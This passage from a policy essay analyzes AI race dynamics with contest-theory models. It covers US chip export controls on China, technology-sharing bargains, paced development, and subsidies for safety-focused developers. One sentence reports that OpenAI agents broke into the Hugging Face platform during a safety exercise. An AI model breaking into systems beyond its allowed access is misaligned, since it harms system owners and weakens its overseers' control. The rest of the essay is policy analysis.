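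China can also escape part of the handicap from export controls through smuggling, remote access and distillation, and by making more of its own chips. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held 90% or more before 2023. That share can rise just because Nvidia sells less, so planned output is a better measure of China's own production. The plans for 2026 are 750,000 of Huawei's latest chips and 500,000 chips from its competitor Cambricon, though each of these chips is still well behind Nvidia's best.

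The knowledge requirement is harder to meet. Whether a longer lead would reduce racing depends on how much the laggard wants to win, and experts disagree about that. Chan thinks that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy, not to reach artificial general intelligence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both could be right, because a country may compete hard in factories and robots while treating the most advanced models as a secondary prize. A designer would need to know which of these prizes a handicap would affect.

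The United States has not shown that it can commit to a rule on chip exports. In 2025 it allowed sales of the H20 chip to China, banned them, and then allowed them again. The temptation to drop a promised rule also arises in repeated contests, but it is stronger here because no court can hold a state to its export policy. Chinese companies therefore have reason to build their own supply of chips even when the rules are loose, and they can't count on the United States to keep an offer of chips in return for restraint.

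The United States wants to win the race. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### When a contestant sets the handicap

In the lottery contest with valuations of 10 and 6, suppose that the favorite can make the underdog's effort count for half.

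| | No handicap | Underdog's effort counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3.75 | 2.84 |
| Favorite's expected payoff | 3.91 | 5.92 |
| Underdog's expected payoff | 0.84 | 0.32 |

A neutral designer who wanted less effort would count the 0.91 of effort saved by this handicap as a gain. But the favorite would spend up to 2.01 to impose the handicap, and the underdog would spend up to 0.52 to escape it. In the chip dispute, the favorite spends on enforcement and on pressuring allies, while the underdog spends on smuggling and new factories. If together they spend more than 0.91 on this struggle, which is itself part of the race, total spending is higher than it would have been without the handicap.

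The underdog can also retaliate. If it makes the favorite's effort count for half too, total effort returns to 3.75, but each unit of effort achieves half as much, so both sides advance more slowly for the same money. China's actual retaliation was less precisely targeted. By May 2025 it had restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and The Cairo Review expected the first costs to fall on companies such as electric vehicle makers.

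Making its own chips is a more lasting way for China to respond to the controls. Chan argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed the government into a chipmaking program comparable to the Manhattan Project, which may speed up China's progress later. Spending on that program is also effort in the race. A static contest model can't capture this response because it treats the handicap as fixed, when the handicap itself gives the other side a reason to reduce it.

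### Does controlling chips amount to design power?

The case that it does rests on how much the handicap matters while it lasts. Chinese developers, particularly startups, are short of computing power, although Chan attributes this partly to a lack of capital. Manufacturing is the tightest constraint. Chinese foundries hope to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years, without the best machines. The single decision to sell China advanced chips would cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from about 10 times to about 2, according to the Institute for Progress projections mentioned earlier.

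Skeptics point to the much smaller lead in models. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Benchmark scores don't convert neatly into months of lead, but the narrowing gap suggests that a handicap on one input has limited effect when ideas and techniques spread easily. The Cairo Review adds that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. It also says the controls block any global agreement on AI safety, which now looks too strong, since the two governments have agreed to talk while the controls remain.

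The United States can use chips to impose a large handicap on a rival for some years, but it cannot hold the handicap steady or stop the rival from responding, so it falls short of being the contest's designer. Its power to impose the handicap might be more useful as something to bargain with.

### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, studies a bargain that needs no designer. Two states do research toward transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Each discovery along the way brings ordinary benefits, but research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one of its older discoveries each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

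In the main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The leader gets all of it until the other side makes the discovery too, and then each side gets half. Doing research lowers a state's own payoff by 1 per period, gives it a 40% chance of a discovery and causes accidents that lower each side's payoff by 0.25 on average. One discovery in ten leads to transformative AI, which gives the winner 1 per period forever and lowers the loser's payoff by 4. A payoff next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now.

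A laggard with no hope of winning would still do research here. One discovery would bring it 0.45 per period forever, worth 8.55 today, so a 40% chance of one is worth 3.42, or 2.17 after subtracting the research cost of 1.25. The bargain is better for the laggard because it receives a discovery 36% of the time (the leader keeps the one that completes the race), which is worth 3.08, at no cost.

The leader may refuse to share its discoveries. Each time it refuses, it avoids losing 8.55. If the laggard can never catch up, these figures imply that the leader loses only about 6.4 from the resulting race, through accidents and the laggard's own discoveries, so it refuses. When the laggard is closer, the leader also risks losing the race, which can be enough to make it share.

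| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would abstain | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Would abstain | Race |

So when the stakes of transformative AI are high and the ordinary benefits are moderate, the gap has to be wide enough to discourage the laggard but narrow enough to worry the leader. If the ordinary benefits are small, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, and if they are very large, no gap does. High stakes can help prevent a race. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's cost from 4 to 1, the laggard would abstain at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear that it never shares.

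A leader that used export controls to widen the gap from 2 to 3 would therefore remove its own reason to bargain. But it could also offer to lift the controls, which Stafford and Trager count as a way of sharing technology. So far the United States has asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue, rather than Chinese restraint, in return for allowing chip sales to China.

Paying the laggard to stop, without sharing technology, can fail because the gap grows while the laggard is idle. Once the laggard is no longer a threat, the leader can stop paying, and a laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing technology makes the leader's promise credible by keeping the laggard close enough to resume racing. The obvious objection is that this preserves the laggard country's ability to race, which it may decide to use.

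Stafford and Trager find the same pattern in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft of 1966 offered little to countries without nuclear weapons. Several of these countries could have built a bomb within a decade, and they insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, which the final treaty of 1968 promised. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. But alliances explain part of this restraint, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also relies on inspectors, who can tell a reactor from a bomb more easily than they could tell an ordinary AI model from a step toward a transformative one.

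In the model, the bargain can survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely and costly. An accident would also reveal the secret research.

### When rivals can pace themselves

The bargain requires one side to give up the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when both sides might slow down together without a regulator. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, whereas stopping was permanent in their earlier model. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

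Suppose that racing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 2, that a racing rival lowers it at a rate of 1, and that safety advances at half of racing speed. If both firms race instead of slowing to the pace of safety, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5. When the risk of disaster, also measured as a rate, is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger and both firms race. When the risk is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because slowing reduces its profit growth by only 1. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms can remain in a state where both race or one where both slow down. Both would be better off slowing down, but neither can bring that about alone.

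Talks could do the most good in this middle range, since each side only needs to be convinced that the other will slow down too. A side may lose little by being wrong about this. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the danger is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.9, the leader still races, even though slowing down against a rival that keeps racing would leave it only 1.5% worse off.

The US government would not welcome the way the firms reach a joint pace. The leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race on and keep its lead.

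Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a model, some time after developing it, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the same growth rates and a constant risk, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay between development and deployment at which pacing can last. That delay can be compared with the 0.35 units of time a racing firm would take to double its profit if its rival stood still.

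| Risk of disaster | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show that secrecy can quickly undo restraint when the risk is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay. Rival states would have to admit foreign or international inspectors to their most valuable laboratories. The model also assumes that undeployed systems are harmless. But the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, according to VOA, so secrecy may be more dangerous than the table suggests.

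### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, and China calls the subject AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said that it respects the American wording, but did not adopt it.

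On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

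None of this changes the rules of the race, since neither side has agreed to slow down, share technology or reveal what its unreleased models can do. McGuire suspects that the relationship can't support much more than the September agreement, though he thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks. That may matter more than it seems, because states have more reason to slow down when both believe the danger is high.

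The incident channel could also help expose hidden work, but a government with a secret project might not report an accident that would reveal it, unless the other side was likely to find out anyway.

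## Favoring a safety-focused AI developer

A government can favor one company over another at home, though no government can set the rules for both the United States and China. It could choose the developer it expects to be most careful and give it earlier access to computing power, or contracts, licenses and data that competitors don't get. A private funder or a chip supplier could do the same. The hope is that the careful company will build the most powerful systems first and take the time to make them safe.

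### Promises and precedents

The clearest promise to favor a safety-focused developer comes from OpenAI, itself an AI developer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

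Contest theory supports OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead. The help would go to a project that is probably already ahead, and a strong competitor would leave the race. But OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival is careful enough, and it has a commercial reason to decide that none is.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that the company's new principles omit it, and concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Altman (2026) mentions only periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. But the charter was still on the company's website in June 2026.

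Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, analyze a government or supplier that charges developers different prices for computing power to make a disaster less likely. They note that cloud providers already do something similar, as in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. This is only an analogy, because Microsoft was investing. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of future profits.

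A government can also favor a safety-focused developer's rival. Desmarais reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. The administration labeled the company a supply chain risk and told federal users to stop using its models, while OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. The dispute was about military use rather than careful development, but it shows that a government may choose a developer for reasons that have little to do with safety.

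### Helping a careful developer that is behind

A developer may be the underdog because it is careful. In the running example, the valuations of 10 and 6 can come from dividing a prize of 30 by unit costs of 3 and 5. The extra 2 is what the careful developer spends on safety for every unit of work on capabilities.

In the all-pay auction, the careful developer wins 30% of the time. A head start of up to 4 doesn't change this, because the rival fully offsets it.

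With a head start *d* above 4, the rival gives up with probability (*d* − 4)/6, and the careful developer wins. If the rival competes, the careful developer has to make an effort too, which it does with probability (10 − *d*)/10. It then wins half the time, because both scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between *d* and 10. Its overall chance is therefore

(*d* − 4)/6 + (10 − *d*)²/120.

At *d* = 7, this is 0.5 + 0.075, or 57.5%. The table compares this case with one where the careful developer is the favorite, at 10 against 6.

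| Careful developer's head start | Its chance as underdog | Total effort | Its chance as favorite | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.80 | 70% | 4.80 |
| 2 | 30% | 6.80 | 73% | 2.93 |
| 4 | 30% | 8.80 | 83% | 1.33 |
| 7 | 57.5% | 4.70 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Giving the underdog a modest advantage intensifies the race, because its rival still values the prize enough to overcome that advantage. If a safety-focused developer is already the favorite, giving it the same advantage makes the race less intense, because the rival can't justify the effort needed to overcome it and the favorite can win with less effort.

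When the careful developer is behind, total effort understates the problem with giving it a head start, because all the extra effort comes from the less careful developer. A head start of 4 raises the less careful developer's effort from 3 to 7. With a head start of 7, total effort is slightly lower than with no head start, but the less careful developer's effort is still 4.25. It doesn't fall back to 3 until the head start reaches 8.

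Cheaper computing power helps the recipient sooner, because it makes each unit of effort count for more. If the careful developer's effort counts for a third more, its chance of winning rises to 40%, though total effort also rises to 6.4. In the lottery contest, a small head start doesn't intensify the race, because the free tickets only replace ones the developer would have bought. Its chance of winning stays at 37.5%, but it could spend what it saves on safety.

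Real rivals may also respond less strongly than the theory predicts, as the favorites in the Bonn bidding experiment did. A government would take a considerable risk by relying on this.

### Who is careful, and for how long?

A government has to identify the careful developer before favoring it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, just as they can't inspect aviation software, and that developers themselves may have inaccurate information about their products' safety.

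A company's description of itself as safety-focused isn't enough to decide whether to favor it. OpenAI and Anthropic both present safety as central to their work, yet Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between them has led to something like a race to build ever more powerful models.

Outside evaluators could supply better evidence. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Altman intends to place outside evaluators in OpenAI's development teams, and that a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to submit new models to independent testing. But a test of this year's model is weak evidence of how a company will behave once it has a large lead.

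OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that carefulness lasts. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to Mint, investors provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its 2023 mission statement said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The version in a tax filing released in November 2025 left out "safely". This was one of several revisions, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

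A missing word is weak evidence about how a company works, and Altman's 2026 principles still include making safe systems. The investors' condition is stronger evidence because it shows that those who provide money or computing power can change the company they support. A government could use the same leverage for safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes such terms in OpenAI's restructuring agreements. Under these terms, the for-profit company must consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions, and the nonprofit oversees those decisions and can appoint and remove the company's directors. Such conditions are more useful if the government can withdraw its favor, which is hard once the company has won the race.

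### Will a leader spend its lead on safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal source for the idea that a leader will use its lead to be more careful. In its model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives the same formula.

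Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so its safety is also 0.3. The formula then shows how helping the trailing team changes the result.

| Help for the team behind | Leader afterwards | Lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.2 | Original leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | Neither | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | Team that got help | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 | Team that got help | 0.6 | 40% |

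The help makes a disaster less likely only if it is more than twice the original gap. By contrast, giving the original leader just 0.2 lowers the chance of disaster to 50%.

All the teams in this model have the same preferences, so it gives no reason to prefer a team with a careful reputation to whichever team is ahead. It also assumes that a wider margin of victory is worth nothing, so the leader has no other use for its lead. But a real developer can earn more by releasing a better AI system even when it has no close rival. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result about a dominant developer is not strictly true if developers value better performance for its own sake.

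The model does support the other half of OpenAI's promise, to stop competing. If capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster falls from 75% to 67% when one of three teams drops out. Any help that team gives the leader would lower the chance further.

Anthropic has explicitly tied its caution to its lead. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the prediction that a developer in a close race will take more risks, but it doesn't show that a developer with a long lead will pause. A company that wants to keep going has reason to decide that its lead is not yet significant. Modestly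 favoring a safety-focused developer might intensify the race without ever giving that developer a long enough lead to make it more cautious.

### Lobbying for the favor

If a government can choose which company to favor, companies will compete to be chosen. Suppose it will give a head start of 7 to whichever of two developers lobbies harder. The careful developer, which values the prize at 6, expects a payoff of 3 if it gets the head start and zero if its rival does, so the head start is worth 3 to it. The rival, which values the prize at 10, would win unopposed with the head start and expects a payoff of zero without it, so the head start is worth 10 to it. If the lobbying is an all-pay auction, the careful developer wins the head start only 15% of the time.

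With a head start of 4, the careful developer wouldn't lobby, because a favor of that size doesn't raise its payoff. Its rival would still value the favor at 8, so a policy meant for the careful developer would go to the rival. A government that judges safety on its merits can avoid this, but companies can spend money on appearing careful.

Developers may also seek an advantage through rules that apply to everyone. InfoCom reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thinks leading developers' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the standards for the rest of the market. Gomez has an interest in this view, since Cohere would have to meet those standards. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI reportedly supports, would impose tests on OpenAI too. But the concern is reasonable, because a rule that costs large companies little and small ones a lot is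 a handicap on the small ones. Such a handicap might even make the race less intense, whatever the motives of the companies that asked for it.

### Power in one company's hands

A head start most reliably eases competition when it is large enough to end the race, but that leaves one company in control of a very powerful technology. If that company turns out to be careless, the government has no comparable developer to turn to. The same conflict appears in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company both to assist a single careful project and to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power.

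OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues that competition helps prevent such concentration. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as preferring an industry where many companies can succeed, rather than a race with a "sole winner". This view also suits OpenAI's interests, since a government might pick another company.

However, competition reduces safety. In Gan's model of racing labs, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% with three labs to 53% with two, because each lab has less reason to hurry. This comparison assumes the total danger at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs.

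Competition law may also limit what companies can agree to do. According to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that coordination between the largest developers could count as restricting output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the US government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks none is necessary. A developer that agreed to stop competing with a rival, as OpenAI's charter promises, could face the same objection.

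### Cheaper computing power or paid safety work

Jensen and colleagues test whether subsidies can remove the need to pick a winner. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance, as in the lottery contest. A disaster harms everyone.

Making computing power cheaper for all developers can make them more or less safe, depending on how much gains in performance reduce safety. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that a developer doubles both amounts. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19% if a 1% gain in performance alone lowers them by 0.5%, but fall by 16% if it lowers them by 1.5%. In the second case, identical developers are safer when computing power is more expensive.

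A large enough discount on computing power for a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can use the computing power for safety. A smaller discount can make a disaster more likely. This resembles the effect of giving an underdog a head start, although the developers in Jensen and colleagues' model can start out equal.

Whether the careful developer should get the discount depends on why it is careful. It should get the discount if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, favoring the careful developer often makes a disaster more likely. If it is careful because it considers a disaster worse than its rival does, it is often better to help the less careful developer. That developer can then spend more on safety, and its careful rival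 won't reduce safety much to keep up. Helping the careful developer would push its rival to reduce safety.

For most of these results, Jensen and colleagues computed equilibria under many combinations of assumptions and checked that the pattern held, rather than proving it. They also note that their analysis of careful developers wouldn't apply to a developer that cared only about safety.

None of these discounts depends on how a developer uses the computing power. A government could instead reward or require safety work by any company. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Han and others in which rewards for safe development and taxes on unsafe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can hold back innovation too much.

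In the running example, a payment of 2 for the safety work that goes with each unit of capability work would remove the careful developer's extra cost. If the rival accepted the same payment and did the work, both would value the prize at 10. If a rule instead made both companies do the work at their own expense, both would value the prize at 6.

| Policy | Careful developer's chance | Total effort, all-pay auction | Total effort, lottery | Who does the safety work |
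|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% or 37.5% | 4.80 | 3.75 | Careful developer |
| Government pays for it | 50% | 10.00 | 5.00 | Both |
| Every developer must pay for it | 50% | 6.00 | 3.00 | Both |

(Where two chances appear, the first is for the all-pay auction and the second for the lottery. Effort counts only work on capabilities.)

Both the payment and the requirement make the race more even, which can speed it up, but under either policy both companies do the safety work. The requirement produces less racing than the payment and even slows the race in the lottery contest. In its November post, OpenAI makes a similar case for shared standards, arguing that they would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

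In Gan's model, faster racing would offset part of the gain from better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive at every lab, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But they would respond by racing faster, raising research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Gan makes the same criticism of the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab would still gain as much from going faster.
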